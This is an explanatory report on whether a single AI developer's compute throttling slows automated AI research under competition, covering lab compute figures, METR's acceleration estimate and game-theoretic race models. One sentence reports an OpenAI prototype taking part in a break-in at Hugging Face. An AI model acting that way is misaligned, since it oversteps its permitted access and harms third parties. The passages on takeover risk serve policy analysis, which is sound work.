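# Why unilateral compute throttling by one AI developer may fail under competition

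## Compute as a brake on automated AI research, and the argument that one lab cannot use it alone

Compute throttling is a decision by an AI developer to give less computing power than it could to the research that makes its models more capable. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Throttling drew attention in 2026 because the leading developers were by then using their own models to do much of the work on the next ones, and many of their staff worried that this work would move too fast for anyone to check. A company can cut the compute for such research on its own, without waiting for a law or a treaty. But its competitors can carry on, and many people in the industry argue that a company that slows down alone loses its position and gains little or no safety in return.

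### What a developer does with its compute

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date, including unreleased ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most compute. Each uses its compute to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. Serving customers takes inference, which is running a finished model to produce answers. Capability research consists of training the next model and, before that, running many smaller experiments to find out which changes are worth including. Safety research covers testing how models behave and finding ways to supervise and correct them.

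Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article based on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Serving customers took at most 27% of that, while training, research and the company's own use of its models took at least 66%. Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety work took about 6% of research compute in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research that AI models carried out themselves. Anthropic calls these safety figures conservative because, where compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. From both sets of figures, Anthropic's research share, the fraction of all its compute that goes to capability research, appears to be somewhere around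 60%. This estimate is rough because the two sets cover different periods and some internal use is not research.

In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more of it than the company has. If a manager takes chips away from research, the company can therefore use them to serve paying customers.

### How AI models came to do part of the research

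Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how coding changed inside the company. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. From 2025 they used coding agents, which can edit files on their own, and the present agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

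Writing code is only one part of research. Somebody also has to decide what to try, launch the experiment, watch it, read the result and choose the next step. More recent reports try to measure this wider loop:

- By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).
- In August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging*, explains the term: the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
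- OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours unaided in October, against 23% in March, as OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster the models themselves improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to find out by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

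### Why compute, and what else "slowing down" can mean

Automated AI research uses compute both to run the agents and to run the experiments they launch. Running the agents is expensive on its own. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Compute is easier to withdraw than other research inputs because managers already allocate it team by team and can change the allocation from one week to the next. They cannot take back an idea their staff have already had, and a researcher with nothing to do may leave for a competitor.

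Compute may also become a stronger brake as automation proceeds. OpenAI describes it as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic goes further, saying that if models designed their successors without human help, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly the models found more efficient ways to use it. The second factor matters because research produces those efficiency gains.

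Throttling can lower the research share by a little or a lot, for any length of time, and need not take it to zero. People often confuse it with three other measures. A full pause temporarily stops all training or experiments. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 was only a partial pause, covering one kind of training on its latest models. A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers but lets the developer use it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, so a delay may not slow automated research at all. A ban on using new models for research doesn't restrict compute, and the developer can still use older models for research. OpenAI did something similar when it barred one prototype from research use after the model took part in a break-in at Hugging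 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Outsiders cannot see a compute throttle unless the company reports how it divides its compute, whereas customers quickly notice a delayed release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes publishing this division regularly. A rival that cannot see a throttle has no particular reason to adopt one in response.

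### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph statement that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it permanently. They do not ask any company to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributes much of the statement's reach to this choice, since people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down can still agree to prepare for it.

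The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on the first day, when it held 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026). By 2 August it had grown to 1,324 names, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

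The signatories write that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This explains why a company would be reluctant to slow down alone, but leaves open what would happen if one did. In a comment published beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI likewise writes that no single actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. On this account, a lab that slows down alone risks commercial and technological defeat. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that slowing down alone risks ceding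 ground to less cautious rivals.

The companies have an interest in this conclusion because it gives each of them an excuse for not trying to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's language. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the steps independently. The signatories also held different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

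### The argument in five premises

Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives a plain version of the case against slowing alone. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, that same month might hold several months' worth of progress. Rodriguez grants that nobody knows whether full automation would work this way. Even so, the example relies on several separate claims, and the complete argument needs five:

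1. The throttle really slows the lab that adopts it.
2. Rivals are close behind.
3. Rivals do not slow in step.
4. The capability that the lab holds back is available elsewhere, from another provider or as an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.
5. The rivals who gain are less cautious than the lab that slowed.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak conclusion is that one lab's throttle achieves much less than a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer. The strong conclusion is that it achieves nothing or does harm. Anthropic states both within a few paragraphs, writing that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, and that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. Someone who accepts only the weak conclusion can still want a lab to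 throttle, as a second-best measure or a first move, while someone who accepts the strong one should oppose the throttle even if the lab lost nothing by it.

The weak conclusion rests mainly on premises 2 and 3, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops for a year, while its rivals continue at their old pace and do not depend on the leader's work. The frontier does not advance for six months, until a rival reaches it and moves on, and every later capability arrives six months late. A year-long stop binding every developer would have delayed those capabilities by twelve months, so the unilateral stop achieves half that delay, which is still substantial. With a two-week lead, the delay would be only two weeks, and the weak conclusion would come close to the strong one. The delay would be longer if rivals slowed down because they relied on the leader's published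 ideas or on copying its models, and shorter if automation were speeding them up.

Premise 3 fails if restraint spreads. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, so a visible throttle at one of its rivals could help meet that condition. The record up to September was less encouraging. The company heads agreed that progress should slow but disagreed about how. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that Amodei had called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, that Altman preferred to let companies pace themselves, and that President Trump had rejected new rules.

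Premise 1 can also fail, though it seems obvious. After OpenAI placed security restrictions on a model called Astra in August, the compute for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. A cut in total research compute would be harder to escape than this restriction on one model. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements in training methods and concluded that even caps on compute were unlikely, by themselves, to slow such innovation dramatically. If throttling barely slows the lab, its restraint achieves nothing, but competition is not the reason. The lab also loses no ground to its competitors, so the objection that its restraint does harm no longer applies.

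The claim that restraint achieves nothing depends mostly on premise 4. If an attacker can get equally good hacking help from another company's model, one lab's decision to hold back protects nobody from that attacker. The premise is weakest for frontier capabilities, which few or no other developers have yet, and these are the capabilities that throttling research delays.

If a lab slows down and a rival takes the lead, the result is worse only if the rival takes greater risks, which is premise 5. Every developer can claim that its competitors take greater risks, but not all of these claims can be true. A developer's caution may also change with its competitive position. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The case for harm also depends on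 premises 1, 2 and 3, since without them no rival gains much. A reader who gave each of these four premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four hold at about 41%.

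## How far withholding compute slows the lab that does it

A lab that halves the compute for its capability research probably keeps well over half of its speed. How much it keeps depends on how strongly research responds to compute, which nobody has measured well. Li Gan's 2026 paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an equation for this relationship. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same equation in two companion papers.

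### The progress equation

The equation describes one lab during the takeoff period. That period begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. F is an index of capability, equal to 0 when the period begins and 1 when it ends. It rises at this rate:

rate of capability gain = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is all the compute the lab has installed and x is the share it uses for capability research, so x × K is its research compute. The exponent ε, the research elasticity, measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. If ε is 1, halving the compute halves the speed, and if ε is 0, compute makes no difference. Gan sets ε at one half, so speed is proportional to the square root of compute. Quadrupling the compute then doubles the speed, and halving the compute reduces the speed to about 71% of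 its original level.

The remaining term, φ(F), is research productivity, meaning how fast research goes with a given amount of compute when a model of capability F helps. Through this term, better models speed up work on their successors. In Gan's scenario, φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The lab's compute also doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months and multiplies research speed by √8, or about 2.8. At full speed, research is therefore about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability index and about three for the second.

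"Full speed" here means that half the lab's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and that the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

### How late a throttled lab arrives

Since φ depends only on capability and the other factor only on compute, the two can be separated. Getting from F = 0 to F = 1 takes a fixed total of research capacity, which is (x × K)^ε added up over the months. A lab with a smaller research share needs the same total and collects it more slowly. Setting its total equal to that of the full-speed lab gives the arrival date T, in months:

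e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ and T₀ are the research share and arrival date at full speed, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which equals ε times the growth rate of compute. In the scenario, research capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γT) is 2^(T/12).

At full speed the last bracket is 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. If the lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the factor in front is √2 and the right-hand side is 3.59. That is 1.84 doublings of 12 months each, so the lab arrives after 22.1 months. With a 5% share, the factor is √10, the right-hand side is 6.78, and the lab arrives after about 33 months. Giving up half the research compute delays the lab by 4.1 months, and giving up nine tenths delays it by about 15.

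Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that, with the elasticity of one half and no growth in compute, halving the research share would lengthen the 18 months to 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months. If speed were instead proportional to the share, the period would double to 36 months. Growth in compute cuts the 7.5-month delay by 3.4 months, to 4.1, because the slower lab reaches each later stage at a later date, when it has more chips. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, and the full-speed period were still 18 months, halving the share would delay the lab by 5.4 months, and cutting the share to 5% would delay it by almost 22.

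The same formula shows how much rests on the elasticity:

| Research elasticity | Arrival at a 25% share | Arrival at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.6 months | 27.5 months |
| 0.5 (Gan's value) | 22.1 months | 33.1 months |
| 1 | 23.4 months | 36.9 months |

Research productivity cancels out of the formula, so the 22.1 months doesn't depend on whether better models make research ten times as fast, as long as the full-speed period stays at 18 months. The starting share matters only through the ratio x₀/x, so halving the share from 60% gives the same delay as halving it from 50%.

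Nobody has measured these inputs in a lab during a takeoff. The 18-month figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and gives the number "for the sake of example". Gan assumed the elasticity, the tenfold rise in productivity and the 50% research share, then fitted a constant in φ so that the full-speed path takes 18 months.

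The growth of compute has the most evidence. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Gan calls this a fast case, and spending is only a proxy for chips. A smaller share of that spending went to serving paying customers than the 45% in the scenario.

### Most of the delay comes early

The AI Futures Project objects to holding the share of compute used for research at a constant low level because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and the models are good enough to help with safety work.

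Gan's equation gives the same pattern. At a 5% share, the lab reaches the halfway point of the index after about 29 months instead of 15, so about 14 of the 15 months of delay come in the first half. The second half takes about four months instead of three. By the end, the lab is advancing at 76% of the full-speed lab's pace at the same capability, despite having a tenth of the research share, because it gets there 15 months later, when it has far more compute. To get its extra months near the end, a lab would have to keep lowering its share as its models improved.

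The months gained early may still be valuable. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that also protects later, stronger models, so gaining time early lowers the eventual danger. The benefit is smaller if methods that work on weak models fail on strong ones.

### The replay identity and temporary throttles

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes another consequence of growing compute, which it calls the replay identity. Suppose a lab stops capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff period, and its compute quadruples in that time. One eighth of the new total equals half of the old total, so the lab can now follow the original full-speed path with one eighth of its compute. It reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late and has three eighths of its compute left over for safety research or customers.

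Growth in compute limits how far a constant throttle can set a lab back. If research compute doubles every six months, a lab that halves its research share will have as much research compute after six months as the full-speed lab had at the start. Because it also makes some progress in the meantime, it always stays less than six months behind, whatever the elasticity of progress with respect to compute. For a cut to one tenth, the limit is just under 20 months.

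How much a temporary throttle delays a lab depends largely on what the lab does afterwards. If it stops for the first year and then returns to a 50% share, it restarts with four times its original research compute and at twice its original speed. By the formula, it finishes after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months later than originally scheduled. To finish a full year late, it would have to hold its share at one eighth throughout the takeoff period. A promise to stop for a year may therefore delay the lab by much less than a year unless it also covers the share the lab returns to.

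The delay also depends on when the stop begins. The same year-long stop delays the lab by 10.6 months if it begins in month 15, because the lab has little research left to do on its larger stock of chips. A complete six-week stop, the minimum delay Anthropic announced in November for its next large training run, sets the lab back about 15 days if it begins at the start of the takeoff period and about 36 days if it begins in month 15.

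The lab that stops for a year and returns to its old share goes from the first milestone to the last in 11.2 months of active research instead of 18, so its staff have less time to study the safety of each new model. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry that if an international agreement broke down, compute that had built up unused for capability work could produce a very fast takeoff.

All of this assumes that the lab's chips keep arriving on schedule. That is reasonable for a short throttle, since Anthropic says it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well ahead of use. Gan concedes that a lab that could find no use for the freed compute would eventually build less. Its stock of compute would then grow more slowly, and it would make up less of the lost time.

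### What gets past a throttle

The equation treats research compute as a single quantity, but a real cut would fall unevenly. Managers would presumably drop the largest and least promising experiments first and keep the small ones. That is one reason to expect an elasticity below one, and it fits Barnett's doubts about how much caps on compute can do. But small experiments can't replace large training runs. The AI Futures Project notes that a lab could do no frontier training at all if it had to spend all its compute on serving customers. When the throttle ended, the lab would have a backlog of ideas that staff had tested only on a small scale.

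People can also keep working on efficiency, which the AI Futures Project lists among the biggest pitfalls of even the strictest rule. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task. The central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain per year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. At the central rate, a lab that halved the compute for its research agents would need about nine months to get as much work out of them as before. It would still be behind where it would have been without the cut, because the same gains would have applied to twice the compute. A throttled lab might also gain efficiency more slowly, since the historical rate came from labs that were not holding back.

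A lab that knows a throttle is coming can have its models generate training data beforehand and use it later, which is easier than moving the training itself. It could also buy such data from another company during the throttle, or train on records of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither, with auditors inside each company to check. A lab that throttles voluntarily has no such auditor unless it invites one.

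Safety research also advances capabilities, since labs often learn how to improve a model by working on how to control it. The AI Futures Project models a rule under which 70% of compute serves customers, 25% goes to safety and 5% goes to capability research. It counts the capability gains from the safety work as equivalent to another 5% of compute for capability research. In Gan's formula, raising the effective share for capability research from 5% to 10% brings arrival forward from 33 months to 28, which removes a third of the delay.

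### Whether compute or research effort is the bottleneck

Research needs both compute to run experiments and effort to come up with ideas, write code and interpret results. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace the other. If it is zero, the inputs are strict complements, so the scarcer one limits progress and adding more of the other doesn't help, while above one they are good substitutes. This elasticity is different from the research elasticity in Gan's equation, but it helps determine what that elasticity should be.

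Estimates of how well research labour can substitute for compute vary widely. Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, reports that Whitfill and Wu's 2025 estimates range from strict complements to substitutes. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI automation, and also tests values from 0 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy. None of these figures is based on observing an AI lab that lost compute.

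Tadepalli's formula for research output covers the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments and training. Suppose that AI supplies three times as much research labour as the human staff and can do half of all research tasks. Halving the compute for AI researchers then lowers research output by about 23% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.61, and by about 27% if it is 0.83. If the elasticity is zero, research output does not fall, because the tasks that only humans can do already limited output.

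The loss grows with automation. If AI can do 70% of the tasks instead of half, the same cut at 0.61 reduces output by about 37%, and when humans contribute almost nothing, the loss approaches 50%. A throttle that barely slows a lab today could slow it substantially later in the takeoff. Gan's equation does not capture this change because it assumes a constant elasticity.

If research effort and experiments are strict complements and experiments are the scarce input, research speed is proportional to experiment compute, however many agents the lab runs. A throttle can therefore be very strong or nearly useless, depending on which input is scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect compute to matter more as automation advances, which favours the strong case. Even then, by the table above, an elasticity of 1 adds only 1.3 months to the delay from halving the share, because compute growth still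 offsets most of the loss.

The dispute matters more for a lab that freezes its research compute. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed staff. That would require each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI researchers, and AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The central estimate is that efficiency doubles 1.07 times per doubling of effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the first condition could easily fail. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. If both hold, freezing compute only postpones the acceleration. If either fails, growth on a frozen stock of chips eventually slows, and a lab that kept its research compute frozen would hold itself back far more than it would by withholding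 any constant share of a growing stock.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic's pace of research on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. It published the assessment on 5 November 2026, after working with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the figure very uncertain and thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

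The main evidence is a score that Anthropic computes from benchmark results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The score covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

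METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that none of these explains how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from using AI in research.

That gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic would slow down if it stopped using AI in its research entirely but left its experiments alone. If the pace is now twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would drop to about 1.2 times its old pace, 40% below its present speed. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the slowdown would be between 18% and 53%. Reducing the agents' compute would slow the company less, since staff would keep the most useful agents running.

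METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back further progress over the next 12 months, though it is not confident of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The finding also concerns a company whose compute keeps growing, and a deep cut could create a bottleneck that such a company doesn't face.

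Other evidence on the speed-up is mixed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI applied a measure similar to METR's main one to its own models and found only a small increase in the models' rate of progress, even though its researchers valued AI's help highly.

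## Why rivals have reason to keep going when one lab slows

A lab that throttles its research falls some months behind, and its rivals can use those months to get ahead of it or slow down too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the formal argument about which they will choose. It models safety precautions rather than compute, but the incentive is similar because a developer that takes more care is more likely to lose the race.

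In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

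If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting precautions slightly improves a team's odds of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. These effects balance at a precaution level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, µ is the maximum capability, and e measures how much each team dislikes a rival winning. If that figure exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams know each other's capabilities, it is 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions further.

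The paper's analysis ends at this equilibrium, where neither team would gain by changing its choice alone, but the same model can be used to work out what one team could achieve by itself. If one team commits to complete precautions and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to just 44%. If the other team knows of the commitment and adjusts, its best choice is to raise its own precautions from 0.5 to about 0.82. It then wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. So even in the simplest race, the value of one developer's restraint depends mostly on how its rival responds.

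### Gan's race between labs

The 2013 model doesn't include compute or dates. Gan adds both in the paper on prizes and shared hazard. It uses the progress equation from the previous section to calculate a lab's arrival date T from its research share, where T is the date the lab completes the takeoff period. Each of N identical labs picks one research share and keeps it throughout. Safety research always gets 5% of compute, and whatever remains after both kinds of research goes to customers.

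The research share also determines how much danger a lab creates. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and it builds up each month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both parts, and in the baseline a year of it reduces the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard more than the extra time raises it, so delay makes the lab safer, though it would add danger if safety research produced no useful knowledge.

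A lab's hazard summed over the whole takeoff period is its cumulative hazard, H. When all labs choose the same share, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At a 50% research share H is 1.39, which makes that chance 75%. Each lab then tries to maximise this payoff:

payoff = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × p)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. It averages over all labs because a catastrophe at any one ruins them all, and each accounts for 1/N of the danger. The second factor discounts later arrival at a rate r of 0.25% a month. B is the value of a surviving lab whether or not it leads the market, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

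A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, and Gan sets κ at 0.075. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other therefore has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. The prize is worth three times B, so it makes up half of the three labs' combined value, a fraction Gan calls π.

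### The test for one more month of delay

When three labs each use 50% of their compute for research, one more month of delay lowers a lab's cumulative hazard by 0.083. If only one lab waits the extra month, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by a third of that, and every lab's chance of survival improves by about 2.8%.

The lab that waits pays for this improvement alone. It loses 0.25% to discounting. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected value. The gain and the loss come out almost equal, so the lab has no reason to move from 50%. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's general test. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if

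V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all three labs wait together. No lab's odds of winning the prize change, and the whole reduction in hazard counts, so the test is V ≥ r, where r is 0.25% a month. Labs acting together would keep slowing until research took only 0.06% of their compute. The takeoff period would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

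These outcomes differ for two reasons. A lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and arriving early wins it customers that would otherwise go to a rival. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the labs would put 0.33% of their compute into research and the risk would be 12%. If the prize did depend on speed but each lab counted all the danger from its own research, they would put in 3.1% and the risk would be 33%. Neither effect alone produces a race at 50%, but the two multiply, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives three times the relative weight to everything it gains from speed.

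More labs make the race faster. The hurdle (the right-hand side of the test) is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each lab's research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the most it can use after safety. Gan also tries a version in which each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger instead of sharing a given total. The labs' research shares can then fall as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

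### What happens when one of three labs stops

Gan holds one lab at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best responses. The table's column for rivals that stay at 50% is calculated from the same model by averaging the labs' cumulative hazards.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share after responding | Risk if rivals stay at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three adopt the low share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
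|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab cuts research almost to zero, catastrophe risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it applies to all three labs.

Most of this reduction comes from the restrained lab itself, whose cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.06. If its rivals stay at 1.39 each, the average is 0.94 and the risk of a catastrophe during the takeoff period is 61%, down from 75%. The rivals' response lowers the risk further, to 57%. The lab's own restraint therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and its rivals' response for the other four.

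The rivals respond so weakly because they still have each other to beat. With the third lab nearly out of the contest, their hurdle falls only from 8.3% to about 7.6% a month. By the arrival formula in the previous section, a drop from 50% to 35% delays the two rivals by only about two months, so the most capable AI in the industry arrives after 20 months instead of 18. The lab's restraint mainly removes one of three places where a catastrophe could start.

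One lab's slowdown lowers the risk less when there are more labs. If rivals did not respond, one of two labs cutting its research to 0.06% would lower the risk from 53% to about 33%, which is 41% of the common rule's gain. One of three labs would achieve 20% of that gain, and one of five would achieve 9%.

Rivals can also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one lab holds back slightly, each rival's odds of winning the prize improve. A lab with better odds has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow. But as its chance of winning rises from a third towards a half, the contest also becomes closer, and a head start is worth more in a close contest. Gan finds that, with N labs, rivals slow if Π/B is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. For three labs the threshold is 3, which equals the baseline ratio, so the rivals there do not respond to a very small cut. With a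 smaller prize they would speed up. The threshold is 8 for four labs and 15 for five, although labs already at the 95% limit cannot go faster.

### How much rests on judgement

Gan assumes that labs put 50% of their compute into research, then sets κ at the value that would make them choose that share. The 8.3% hurdle therefore shows how strongly leadership would have to attract labs if they did race that fast. The result is sensitive to κ. With κ half as large, the labs would put 8% of their compute into research and the risk would be 49%. With κ twice as large, they would go to the 95% limit and the risk would be 81%. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make the labs choose 50%.

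The level of danger is also a judgement. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan bases the assumption about how much delay helps on the same example, which guesses that a strict safety regime would cut the 75% to 40%. Gan's lower case uses 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of only 5% to 10%, though those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

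When the risk is 25%, the hurdle for racing labs drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Gan does not report how much one lab's restraint would lower the risk in this case. If one lab stopped almost completely while its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would fall from 25% to about 19%, which is 31% of the reduction under the common rule. The size of the danger therefore affects the stakes much more than it affects the share of this reduction that one lab can achieve alone. That share depends mostly on how many labs there are and whether each adds danger of its own.

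The model probably overstates what a lab gives up by slowing, because it leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period, including any from compute moved to customers. The labs also learn nothing from one another in this version, so a leader's pause cannot slow rivals who rely on its ideas. (In a separate, idealised case where every lab publishes its findings at once, the race disappears.)

### Whether every lab adds danger, or only the leader

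The 14 points that the restrained lab contributes depend on Gan's choice to divide the danger equally among the labs. Gan presents this equal split as a way to isolate the effect of competition, not as an estimate of how much danger one more lab adds.

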